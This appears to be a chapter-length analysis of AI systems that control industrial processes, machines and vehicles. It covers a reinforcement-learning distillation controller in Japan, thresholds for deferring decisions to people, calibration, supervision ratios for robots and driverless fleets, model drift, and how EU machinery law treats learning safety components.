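After the maintenance shutdown, the controller ran again for most of a year, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted it. Yokogawa reports that steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions fell by 40% compared with manual control. This figure covers only the steam used to keep the liquid level steady, not the plant's total energy use. An operator who returns every 15 minutes has a reason to keep extra steam flowing as a safety margin, which may explain part of the difference.

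The quality results are less striking. Before the project, the column already met its specification except during brief upsets, and Chemical Processing describes output during the 35 days as equal to an average period of normal operation. Matching skilled people is still a good result for a controller that replaces them, but the improvement was mainly in energy and workload.

By 2026, the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, including regular shutdowns. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa user conference that there had been no problems related to the model. Four years of use is stronger evidence than the 35-day test, because a company would be unlikely to keep a controller that regularly spoiled its product.

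All these figures come from Yokogawa and its customer, and none is an outside measurement of the steam saving. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's account of Sakura's talk, and the METI minutes, although a public record, report what JSR told the ministry. A published comparison with matched weather, raw material and production rates would be needed to show how much of the 40% is due to the controller.

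The accounts also disagree on some details:

- **The advisory period.** Sakura puts it at six months, and JSR told the ministry in 2022 that it lasted three. At four rounds an hour, the operators would have gone through about 17,500 rounds in six months or 8,600 in three.
- **The model after the shutdown.** Yokogawa lists it as a benefit that the same model could remain in use after changes to the plant. Yokogawa's later customer interview describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022.
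- **The claim to be first.** Sakura called the test the first reported case of AI directly controlling outputs in a chemical plant. At the same ministry meeting in March 2022, the oil company ENEOS Corporation said that its own AI had run a different butadiene unit for two days in an earlier autumn, with no one touching the valves.

The model version matters most for judging the technology. If engineers have to revise a controller after each major shutdown, the plant depends on their continued work, and the four-year record comes from a series of models rather than one. The two-day run doesn't make the much longer one at Yokkaichi less significant, but the claim of being "first" needs qualifying.

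In ENEOS Corporation's trial, the system adjusted 12 variables to control about 25 others. Every few minutes, it used a learned model to predict how the readings would develop and searched for the best adjustment that kept them within set limits. At Yokkaichi, by contrast, the training produced a policy that gives valve settings directly. The machine selects the adjustment in both designs, but with the predictive one, an engineer can at least compare the forecast with what happens next.

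### Gas treatment at Fadhili

In October 2025, Yokogawa announced a larger installation at Fadhili, a Saudi Arabian gas plant owned by the oil company Aramco. It controls acid gas removal, which takes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. A liquid containing chemicals called amines absorbs these gases, and steam then heats the liquid to drive the gases off so the plant can reuse it. Circulating too little liquid leaves impurities in the natural gas, while circulating too much wastes steam and power.

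Several coordinated controllers, which Yokogawa calls agents, run the process. They use the same reinforcement learning algorithm that was used on the column in Japan and are unrelated to software agents built on language models. The companies again trained them on a simulator, then introduced them in three phases, covering more of the process each time. Yokogawa (2025) reports that the process uses 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power. It also reports far fewer manual interventions, but gives no figure for them.

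These were initial results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way. They show that a second company was willing to give this kind of controller direct control of a core process, but they are weaker evidence of how well it works than the four years at Yokkaichi.

### Cooling data centres

Some years earlier, Google's data centres moved from using machine learning for advice on cooling to letting it control the cooling directly. In 2016, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that neural networks trained on past sensor readings had helped cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The system recommended settings for equipment such as pumps and cooling towers, and the operators decided whether to apply them. The operators found this took a lot of effort.

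In 2018, DeepMind and Google announced that a new version was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and selected a combination that satisfied safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checked the instructions before carrying them out, and operators could take back control at any time. Energy savings grew from about 12% to about 30% over the first months as the system gathered more data.

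The researchers later tested the method outside Google's own buildings, working with the building-equipment company Trane Technologies. In 2022, they reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites. Savings depend on how efficiently a site ran before, so the lower figures don't necessarily mean that the method had become worse. They do suggest that a buyer shouldn't expect the best result from one site at the next.

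At five-minute intervals, an operator would have had to consider 288 sets of recommendations a day. Having a person approve each one limits how often the system can act and takes up much of the labour that automation was meant to save. Yokkaichi had a similar problem on a smaller scale, since operators in the advisory period still entered the valve settings by hand. In both cases, the companies used the advisory stage to gain confidence and then removed the approval step.

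### A robot that folds boxes

Cooling equipment and distillation columns have a limited number of readings and settings, but a robot handling cardboard or cloth works from camera images, and the material changes shape as the robot touches it. In November 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence published results for a robot policy it had trained on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections from people who took over when the robot was going wrong. A reward for completing the task helped distinguish useful movements from poor ones during training.

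The tasks included making espresso, which the robot did for 13 hours, and assembling boxes for packaging in a factory. On some of the hardest tasks, the added training more than doubled the number completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The company reported these results itself, and a 13-hour run doesn't show how the robot would perform over years of routine production.

The amount of human work a failure rate creates depends on the pace. If a robot assembles 60 boxes an hour and fails on 5%, a person has to deal with three failures an hour. Halving the rate would leave one every 40 minutes. That may be acceptable for boxes, because a worker can throw away a crushed one. At Yokkaichi, the companies reported no manual takeover in 840 hours, and a chemical plant would hardly have accepted one every 40 minutes. A success rate is therefore little help in judging whether a system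 can run unattended unless the consequences of a failure are also known.

### Do these systems decide independently?

The companies describe their controllers as autonomous. Yokogawa (2022) defines "autonomous control AI" as AI that works out the best control method independently and can handle, to a certain extent, situations it has not met before. Whether the controller makes independent decisions is a separate question, and the column gives a clear case on which to test it. The argument that it does has four premises:

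1. A decision is independent if it is a choice among actions that no person made or approved for the case at hand.
2. At each adjustment, the written limits allowed more than one pair of valve settings.
3. People chose the reward, the simulator and the limits, but nobody chose the pair of settings for that moment.
4. The settings took effect without anyone approving them first.

If all four hold, the controller made independent decisions throughout the 35 days.

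The first premise is a definition, and the second is hard to dispute, because the operators would often have picked different settings. Their surprise also supports the third premise, because they knew the column best and would probably have recognised those valve movements if someone had selected them in advance.

The fourth premise was false during the advisory period, when an operator had to accept each of the controller's recommendations and type it in. Once the companies connected the controller to the valves, the same kind of output became an independent decision.

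It would be reasonable to say that the operators approved the settings by watching and not intervening if they had understood each adjustment, had had time to stop it, and had known that they were allowed to. The phone calls suggest that some of them were unsure whether they were allowed to, and an operator who leaves a controller running because the manager hasn't called back has not approved what it is doing.

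#### Conventional controllers also produce unforeseen outputs

A proportional-integral-derivative controller might set a heater to 43.7% power, a value that no engineer foresaw and no one approved. If the column's controller makes independent decisions, this one seems to as well, and the term "independent decision" would then cover almost every automatic device in a factory.

The objection is right that unforeseen outputs don't make a decision independent, since even a pocket calculator gives answers its designer never saw. The heater controller and the Yokkaichi system differ in what people decided beforehand. The engineer who set the heater controller's three weights chose how it should respond to an error, and the 43.7% came from applying that choice. At Yokkaichi, people specified only which results were good, and the training program found a way of responding.

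This distinction does not fully separate learned systems from conventional ones, because some conventional systems also make independent decisions under the definition in the first premise. In advanced process control, engineers write the model of the process, and the software may then calculate the best targets for a stated aim. Similarly, a mobile robot can work out a detour around a crate. In both cases, people supply the aim and the machine works out the action without having been trained.

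A machine can therefore decide independently without learning, but learning makes its decisions harder to check. An engineer can work through a route calculation by hand to find out why the robot turned left. With a trained policy, the engineer usually has to test many situations and infer the pattern, as JSR and Yokogawa did with two years of past data.

#### People still set the aim

The other objection is that the controller only carries out human wishes. People set the goal of saving steam, decided how much a steady level mattered, and chose which valves the controller could move. They compared several versions of the model and accepted one that ran a little high. On this view, the decisions are theirs and the controller is an elaborate tool.

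All of this is also true of the operators whom the controller replaced. Their managers gave them the same aims, the same two valves and similar limits. Yet Yokogawa says that the manual operation depended on the "judgements of plant personnel", and nobody would say that the managers had chosen each valve setting. If an operator makes a decision when choosing a setting to meet someone else's aims, then the source of the controller's aims is no reason to deny that it makes one too.

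Approving the model as a whole is also different from approving each action. After the advisory period, the companies had good reason to expect the controller to behave sensibly in conditions like those they had seen. But they had not seen a full year of weather, and they could not have considered every combination of rain, raw material and waste heat. They judged the controller to be reliable in general, much as a manager might decide that a trainee is ready to work alone.

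The objection does identify a real limit to the comparison, which is that an operator can question the aim. If a valve starts to stick, a person may decide to use more steam for a few hours and call maintenance, despite instructions to save steam. The controller can respond to the sticking valve only if the problem affects its readings and carries some weight in its reward or limits. The controller chooses the valve settings independently, but the people running the plant remain responsible for noticing when the aim no longer fits the situation.

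## When the machine decides alone and when it asks a person

Many automated systems decide most cases alone and hand the rest to people, as the sawmill's software does with doubtful boards and the parcel sorter with unreadable labels. Handing a case to a person is called deferral. The system follows a written rule that compares the model's confidence score with a threshold someone has chosen. It acts on the model's answer if the score reaches the threshold and otherwise leaves the decision to a person.

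### The cheapest threshold

Suppose, as an invented example, that each wrong label from the depot's damage camera costs €20 on average, and that having a worker look at a parcel costs €0.50. Assume for now that the worker is always right. If p is the probability that the model's label is right, acting on the label costs (1 − p) × €20 on average, while asking costs €0.50 whatever p is. Asking is therefore cheaper when

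$$0.50 < (1-p)\times 20, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 1-\frac{0.50}{20} = 0.975$$

At a score of 0.99, acting costs 20 cents on average, so a check would waste 30 cents. At 0.90, acting costs €2 and a check saves €1.50. The general form is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970:

$$\text{defer when}\quad p < 1-\frac{\text{cost of asking}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

To apply the rule, the system only needs to know whether the probability that its decision is correct is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a check that is a fifth as bad as an error, which puts the threshold at 0.8. The system then acts whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so an inaccurate score does harm only if it puts the case on the wrong side of the threshold.

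Errors often have different costs. Sending a damaged parcel on might cost €20, while pulling an intact one off the belt costs €5. The same calculation then gives two thresholds for the probability of damage. The system passes a parcel if the probability is below 0.025, pulls it off if it is above 0.90, and leaves everything in between to the worker. A company that doesn't know its error costs can limit the number of checks instead. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a method that caps the share of each kind of case sent to people. A cap suits a depot with only one worker at the table, although some checks may then cost more than they save.

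### Fewer questions under the same rule

Suppose the camera system processes 10,000 parcels a day and refers the 2,000 that score below 0.975 to a person. The depot installs a new model and keeps the threshold, but now only 1,000 parcels a day score below it. The system therefore decides on 9,000 parcels a day alone instead of 8,000. The manager approved the threshold but not how many decisions the system could make alone, so its autonomy increased without anyone changing the rule.

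If the new model is better, having workers check fewer parcels is what the depot wanted. For example, if the model is right about 99% of the 1,000 parcels that workers no longer check, its ten errors cost €200, but the depot saves €500 on checks.

But the new model might give the same answers as the old one, only with higher scores. Suppose it gives those 1,000 parcels a score of 0.975 but is right on only 93% of them. If it were right on 97.5%, its 25 errors would cost €500 and the depot would break even. At 93%, it makes 70 errors, which cost €1,400, so the depot loses €900 a day.

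Workers cannot tell the two models apart, because each halves the number of parcels sent to them. The depot can distinguish the models only by checking parcels that the system decided alone. Checking 400 of those scored at about 0.975 would cost €200. About 10 of the labels will be wrong if the scores are accurate, and about 28 if the model is right only 93% of the time. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. The depot has to arrange this sampling itself, because deferral sends workers only the low-scoring cases, so they do not see the confident mistakes.

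### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) gives the formal definition:

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad\text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Here Y is the correct answer, Ŷ is the model's answer, and P̂ is its confidence score. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that gives every parcel a confidence score of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but under the depot's rule it would send every parcel to the worker.

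The common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. An engineer groups cases by score, finds the gap in each group between the average score and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. This average can be small even when the miscalibration is expensive. If the gap is 4.5 percentage points for 1,000 of the depot's 10,000 parcels and zero for the rest, the average is only 0.45 points, yet the depot loses €900 a day. The depot should therefore check calibration separately for scores around its threshold.

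*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that in the neural networks of its time, calibration got worse even as the error rate fell. A supplier's claim of higher accuracy therefore does not show that a model's confidence scores are suitable for deciding when to ask a person. The paper's preferred remedy was temperature scaling. A network computes its scores from a raw value for each possible answer. Temperature scaling first divides all these values by one number, which engineers choose using data they have set aside. As *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains, this changes the model's confidence but not its accuracy, since the highest value stays the highest.

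For the depot's two labels, dividing the logits by about 1.42 would lower a score of 0.975 to 0.93. A parcel would then need an original score of about 0.994 to bypass the worker's table.

Temperature scaling uses one number to correct general overconfidence, so it can't single out a particular kind of case. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances* applied it to its classifiers before searching for confident errors, so that the errors it found would be systematic and not just a product of poor calibration. At the depot, such errors might occur on boxes with a printed pattern that resembles a tear.

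### Inputs unlike the training data

Suppose a customer starts sending foil pouches, but the model was trained only on cardboard boxes. It still returns a label and a score, both calculated from patterns it learned on boxes. An ordinary score doesn't separately measure how unfamiliar the image is. If a ripped pouch resembles an intact box in the features the model relies on, the model might label it "intact" with a score of 0.99. Temperature scaling on pictures of boxes would not correct this.

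Ovadia, Nado and Dillon (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared many methods of estimating uncertainty on inputs that differed from the training data. The usual calibration after training fell short, as did several other methods. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) tested five methods applied during training in combination with ten applied afterwards. It notes that most researchers had long evaluated new methods on data from the same source as the calibration data. A supplier's calibration figures may therefore describe conditions that the buyer won't have for long.

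As a simple precaution, the depot can adopt a written rule that every new kind of packaging goes to the table until workers have checked enough of it. However, somebody has to notice that the packaging has changed. Retraining the model on pouches would also change its scores, so the depot would have to check the scores again.

### Taking the person's mistakes into account

The depot's threshold of 0.975 assumed that the worker is always right. If the worker is right with probability q, asking costs €0.50 for the check plus (1 − q) × €20 for the worker's own mistakes. The system should then defer when

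$$p < q-\frac{0.50}{20} = q-0.025$$

With a perfect worker, this gives 0.975 again. With a worker who is right 95% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.925. Checking the 1,000 disputed parcels would then cost €1,500 (€500 in labour and €1,000 for the worker's 50 mistakes), while leaving them to the model would cost €1,400. The depot would save €100 a day by not checking them, even though the model's scores are too high.

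People are also better at some cases than at others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if asking the expert carries no penalty, a system makes the fewest errors when it defers every case on which the model is no more likely than the expert to be right. It is hard to estimate how likely each is to be right. In learning to defer, a problem that *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces to Madras and colleagues, the system learns from examples when to hand a case to a person.

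Mozannar and Sontag's training data include the expert's answers as well as the correct ones. Their model has an output for each possible answer and an extra one for "defer". A training program adjusts the model to reduce

$$L = -\log s_y - \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log s_{\text{defer}}$$

Here y is the correct answer, m is the expert's answer, and the s values are the shares the model assigns to its outputs, which add up to 1. The first term is large when the model assigns the correct answer a small share. The second term applies only if the expert was right, and is large when the model assigns "defer" a small share. Training on both terms together lets the model defer on cases the expert handles well and use its limited capacity on the rest.

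In one experiment, Mozannar and Sontag simulated a person by drawing from the labels that 50 online workers had given each of a set of small photographs. This simulated person was right 95.2% of the time overall, 91.0% for cats and 97.8% for horses. Together, the person and the jointly trained model reached 96.3%, with the model deciding 52% of the images. They also tested the more obvious approach of estimating the model's confidence and the person's separately and letting the one with the higher estimate decide. The model then decided 79% of the images, but the combined accuracy was 95.1%, about the same as the person's alone.

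The separate approach gave the machine more autonomy without improving accuracy, but it needed less than half as many human answers as the jointly trained system, and the experiment didn't count the cost of those answers. At the depot's prices, the jointly trained system would still be cheaper, but the separate approach would be cheaper if a check cost more than about €0.86.

Deferring cases to a person can also change who suffers from the errors. Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that flag offensive tweets, and compared how often they wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English with how often they wrongly flagged other tweets. The rates differed by 0.226 for the model alone and by 0.03 for a simulated reviewer, but by 0.449 when the researchers combined the two by comparing confidence. Adding an even-handed reviewer therefore doesn't necessarily make the whole system fairer, because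 the result also depends on which cases the reviewer gets.

Later research covers arrangements closer to a real workplace. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* describes an extension of the method from one expert to several, in which the system must also choose whom to ask. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers a system that keeps learning as cases arrive and whose experts vary. All these methods rely on the experts' past answers, but the experts may perform differently once they see only the cases a machine has passed on.

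### Robots that ask for help

A person's instruction to a robot may be ambiguous. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal, the robot can't work out which one the person meant by getting better at recognising bowls. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system built for such cases. A large language model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five.

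KnowNo does not take these scores at face value. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the cut-off from past results:

1. The researchers collect 400 example situations and mark the correct next step in each.
2. They record the score that the model gave to each correct step.
3. For a target of 85%, they find the highest cut-off that at least 341 of the 400 correct steps reach. The published system is slightly more cautious, to allow for an unlucky choice of examples.
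4. In a new situation, KnowNo keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. If exactly one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person chooses.

If new situations resemble the 400 examples, the correct step will be among the options kept at least 85% of the time, even if the model is badly calibrated. A poor model leads to more requests for help, whereas under Chow's rule an overconfident model makes more mistakes. Google's PaLM-2L and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 both met the 85% target, but PaLM-2L needed help in 67% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 86%. These rates are mainly of historical interest because both models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on a particular model. Software agents in offices can also pause and ask a person, with or without such a guarantee.

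The guarantee covers the robot's plan but not its movements. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot with PaLM-2L that could ask for help had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, since a robot can choose the right object and still fail to carry out the plan. When it could not ask for help, it had the right plan in 62% of trials. In another test, an arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's partly hidden preferences. The plan succeeded in 76% of trials, just above the target of 75%, but the arm needed help at least once in 92% of them. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so robots might need less help in ordinary work.

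Ren and colleagues also assume that the robot's description of the scene is correct and that the person answers truthfully. If the vision software reports the metal bowl as plastic, the robot may not ask. The 85% success rate is an average over all situations, so it could be much lower in a rare and dangerous kind of situation.

### Sharing people among robots

Requests for help limit how many robots one person can look after. If each robot needs three minutes of help four times an hour, it takes up 12 minutes of a person's time every hour, so one person can serve at most five robots. In practice the number is lower, because two robots will sometimes need help at once. Halving the number of requests would double the limit to ten.

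In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied which robots should get help first when robots far outnumber people. All the robots in their fleet share one learned policy. When a supervisor takes over one robot, the system adds the supervisor's actions to the training data, so a single correction can improve the whole fleet.

Their best method gives priority to robots that are stuck, then to those whose policy is uncertain, and then to those likely to get stuck. At the start, however, it leaves stuck robots where they are, because resetting a robot produces no training data, while steering one produces it when it is most useful.

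The researchers simulated 100 robots with ten supervisors and measured successful tasks relative to the supervisors' time. The new method scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. But the supervisors were programs, and the simulation assumed that they always understood the situation and could switch robots without delay. One task, turning a cube with a robot hand, proved too hard for the policy in the time available, so quick resets may only have given it more chances to drop the cube.

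In a physical test, two people supervised four robot arms over the internet as the arms pushed small cubes. The new method again performed best, but only by a small margin. People often choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, and a policy trained on their choices becomes uncertain where it doesn't need help. The large gain in simulation is therefore poor evidence of how many robots a human supervisor could handle.

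### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

Driverless vehicles in the United States provide field data on a much larger scale. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for about 43 vehicles, although some of the fleet is presumably parked or charging at any moment. The vehicles drove over 4 million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for every hour an agent was on duty.

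The ratio doesn't establish that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations without human input, although the website Human Progress draws that conclusion and it may be true. An exchange typically lasts only seconds, so each agent can answer many requests. If each answered one a minute, 70 agents could answer about 700,000 a week, which is more than one for each of the roughly 400,000 rides Waymo provides weekly.

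*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office asked refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles. Waymo told the senator that requests per mile have fallen, without giving a number, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. A count of requests would therefore overstate how much people contribute.

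Motional, another developer of driverless cars, reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. It attributes the drop to better lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres. These figures are shares, so the total number of interactions may not have fallen. Motional also says that plans reviewed by its staff can become training data, much as in the experiments by Hoque and colleagues.

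Unlike a parcel, a moving vehicle can't always wait for an answer. Motional's cars typically stop or slow down before requesting help, while Waymo's keep making driving decisions as they wait. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, it should still be able to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can drive a car directly at up to 10 miles an hour.

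In most of these arrangements, the remote worker only advises and the vehicle can reject the advice. This is weaker than deferral at the parcel table, where the worker's answer is final. The ability to reject advice should also protect against wrong answers, but it didn't in a case investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Applying the depot's formula here would require knowing how often the remote workers' answers are right, which the companies didn't report in their replies to the senator.

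## Systems that change after installation

An approval or test result describes a system as it was on the day of the test. The depot's threshold, for instance, is only right while the camera model and the parcels stay much as they were. Three kinds of change can occur after installation, and each needs a different check. A supplier may replace the model, the model may keep learning, or the conditions around it may change while the model stays the same.

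### What can change, and who would notice

In a frozen model, the developers fix the adjustable values before delivery, and nothing that happens at work alters them. The same image normally gets the same label in June as in January. Decisions change only if someone changes the settings around the model, such as the confidence threshold, and a settings log can record who did so. While the settings and the work stay the same, the original approval still describes the system. Intertek, a testing company, says in its article *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) that the vast majority of AI systems in use are of this kind.

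Some suppliers retrain a model at intervals and install the new version, as the engineers at Yokkaichi did after the 2022 shutdown. The model does not change between installations. The supplier knows when a new version arrives, but the operators may not if it comes over the internet at night. The old approval still covers the machine's motors and guards, but the new version may handle any case differently, so someone has to test the model again.

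A model that learns in operation adjusts its own parameters as it works, for example each time a worker overrules it. These changes happen without a new installation, so there is no obvious date on which to retest. Two identical inspection cameras in two factories can differ within weeks. If workers at one factory overrule their camera to accept scratched parts and meet a target, the camera learns to accept scratches, and those workers are unlikely to report it. An approval can cover how the model learns and the limits on what it can do, but not the decisions it will be making in six months.

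A frozen model can also draw on stored information that changes. An inspection program might compare each part with a library of reference pictures. If a worker adds a slightly bent part to the "good" pictures, the program may start to accept bent parts, although nobody has retrained it. An engineer who checks only the model file will find no difference, so the approval has to cover the library and who may edit it. Changes in the program's surroundings are harder to notice because nobody edits anything.

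### A new supplier's castings

Drift is a change, after training, in the kinds of inputs a model receives or in what counts as the right answer. For example, a factory might use a camera model to find cracks in metal castings. The developers trained the model on castings from one supplier, which have a dull surface. If the factory switched to a supplier whose castings were just as good but shinier, glare could cause the model to miss some cracks and to mistake reflections for cracks elsewhere.

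| Per day | Old supplier | New supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Defective castings rejected | 95 | 60 |
| Defective castings passed | 5 | 40 |
| Good castings rejected | 49 | 84 |
| Total rejected | 144 | 144 |
| Correct decisions | 98.9% | 97.5% |

The factory now passes eight times as many defective castings, but a manager who tracks either the number of rejects or the accuracy would see little reason to worry. The number of rejects is the same as before, and accuracy has fallen by only 1.4 percentage points because most castings are good.

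Rechecking rejected castings takes little work and can provide a warning. The share of good castings among the rejects rises from 34% to 58%, so a worker who rechecks 50 would find about 29 good ones instead of 17. However, the share would also rise if the new supplier delivered fewer defective castings. To measure how many defects get through, inspectors have to recheck castings that the camera accepted. In 1,000 of those, they would expect to find about one defect with the old supplier and eight with the new one.

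Software can also compare new images with the training images and detect that the new ones are brighter. Nobody has to label the castings, but the comparison doesn't show whether the brightness affects the decisions. It also misses changes in the right answer that don't alter the images, for example when a customer starts refusing scratches that it used to accept.

The obvious remedy is to retrain the system on the shiny castings, but the result depends on which castings inspectors label. If they label only those in the reject bin, the training data will include none of the 40 defects that the camera misses each day, and the new version may keep missing such defects. It may also do worse on dull castings, so the factory should test it on both kinds in case it returns to the old supplier.

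EU machinery law treats planned and unplanned changes differently. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change to a machine that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain extra protection. According to the recitals, the original risk assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees. A switch to shinier castings seems to fall outside both provisions, since it changes neither the machine nor its software. Users therefore have to watch for drift themselves, even if they have not changed the machine.

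### Random and systematic faults

Engineers who assess safety controls distinguish random faults from systematic ones. A random fault occurs at an unpredictable moment, such as when a relay's contacts weld together after years of use. Engineers can estimate how often this happens and fit a second relay in case the first fails. A systematic fault is a mistake in the design that reappears whenever the same conditions do. Software does not wear out, so assessors have traditionally treated all its faults as systematic and relied on careful programming, review and testing to remove them.

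Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021) argue in *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* that this assumption no longer holds for most machine learning. The team works for KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, and for the country's federal institute for occupational safety and health. Their example is a control system that keeps learning while in use. Even if its programming is free of mistakes, it can learn a strategy that conflicts with what its developers wanted. They add that frozen models can also be hard to verify. Training data contain only some of the possible inputs, so nobody can reliably rule out a wrong decision on the rest.

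The argument is more convincing for systems that keep learning than for frozen ones. A frozen model normally repeats its mistake whenever it receives the same image, as a systematic fault does. But an engineer can't find the faulty line in a network with millions of values, or list all the images that trigger the mistake. In practice, the errors seem random and are most usefully described by a rate, such as one missed person in 1,000.

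Adding a second copy of a frozen model does not protect against its errors the way adding a second relay protects against random faults. If two relays each fail once in 1,000 operations for unrelated reasons, they fail together about once in a million. If a frozen model misses a person once in 1,000 images, a second copy given the same image will miss the same person, so the rate stays at one in 1,000.

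### How engineers have responded

Engineers can keep learned components out of safety functions. Mattiuzzo and colleagues compare two driverless transport vehicles that both use machine learning to improve their navigation. In the first, conventional software adjusts the speed to avoid collisions, and assessors can judge the risk with proven methods. In the second, a model that keeps learning adjusts the speed. The team concluded that proven methods could not show the second vehicle's risk to be acceptable, so it did not meet the machinery law of the time.

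Even with this separation, a learned component can affect safety by changing how often the safety function has to act. In one of the team's examples, a laser cutting machine learns better ways to lift finished parts out of a metal sheet. Guards keep people away from the table, but someone has to open them when a part gets stuck. Suppose the device that stops the machine when a guard opens fails once in 10,000 openings. With two openings a day, it would fail about once in 14 years, but with 20 a day it would fail about once in 16 months. A lifting strategy that caused more jams would therefore increase the risk even if the guards stayed the same. For this reason, the team wants the risk assessment to limit how often the learned strategy can make the safety function act.

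If a learned component must be part of a safety function, developers can choose a simple model and keep it fixed after installation. In an aluminium casting plant that Mattiuzzo and colleagues describe, a decision tree looks for faults in the sensors, network and hardware, and triggers a safe stop if it finds one. A decision tree is a series of tests that a person can read, such as whether a pressure is above a certain value, so engineers can check it with recognised software methods. Decision trees are much less suited to recognising people in camera images.

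For models that keep learning, the team proposes checking after each round of learning that the machine still respects the limits in its risk assessment. They also discuss assurance arguments, which the nuclear and aerospace industries have long used. In these, developers assemble strong evidence, short of proof, that a system is safe. However, assessors then judge mainly how the developers worked rather than verifiable properties of the product, and somebody first has to show that the criteria for a good argument are complete and reliable.

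*AI-Driven Safety Systems* (Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent prototype with a lathe and a robot arm. It combines sensors that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. A trained model finds people in camera images, while antennas track radio tags in their work clothes. Written rules then determine whether the system stops the machines or raises an alarm, and the conventional safety functions remain in place.

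The researchers claim that using both technologies reduces both missed hazards and false alarms. A simple rule generally can't do both. If each sensor misses a person once in 100 times, independently of the other, a machine that stops when either one detects somebody will miss only one person in 10,000, but it will also stop for both sensors' false alarms. The prototype was still in testing, and the team acknowledges that the reliability of the whole supervisory system is difficult to determine.

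### The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour"

EU law may also treat a model differently depending on whether it is frozen. The machinery regulation lists products that need an outside assessment. Two entries in the European Parliament's summary cover safety components, and systems built into machines, that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensure safety functions. A safety function is one whose failure would raise the risk of injury, such as stopping a robot when a person comes near. The regulation defines 38 terms, but not "self-evolving behaviour". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the machinery rules in July 2026, did not define it either.

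On the narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after they are sold. Other passages support this reading. Recital 12 refers to machinery that "can learn to perform new actions". A passage quoted by IBF Solutions, a firm that sells compliance software, requires manufacturers to assess hazards that might arise during a machine's lifecycle from the "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour. A frozen model does not evolve after the sale, so its manufacturer would have no such hazards to assess.

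Intertek argues for a broad reading, under which most trained models count even if they are frozen. It says the law is meant to address unpredictable behaviour, which comes from training whether or not the training continues. A frozen neural network that monitors a machine for dangerous anomalies would therefore be covered. Intertek refers to research and expert interpretations but does not identify them. The broad reading would also bring it more customers, because it sells testing and assurance services for machinery and AI, which it links to at the end of the short version of its article.

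Intertek has a commercial interest in this argument, but the regulation offers some support for it that Intertek does not mention. The Commission can consider uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks as one ground for adding a category to the strictest part of the list. As the German team pointed out, that uncertainty affects frozen models too. But Intertek goes too far when it extends the term to predictive maintenance in general, because the two entries require a safety function, and a model that only estimates when a pump will wear out does not usually have one.

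Official guidance has not settled the matter. Four manufacturers' associations complained that the meaning was unclear and asked for the AI provisions to apply later, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. European trade unions opposed any delay, and the associations dropped their request in 2026. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) records that the official guide to the regulation will not be binding. That April, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) noted a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions among the guide's drafters. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that they had still not fully agreed on the text about these functions in October. The four chapters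 approved in November deal with other subjects, such as cybersecurity and vibrations.

The readings give different results for a learned component that stops a robot when it detects a person:

| Detector | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Not covered | Covered |
| Retrained and replaced at intervals | Probably not covered if people test and release each version | Covered |
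| Keeps learning in operation | Covered | Covered |
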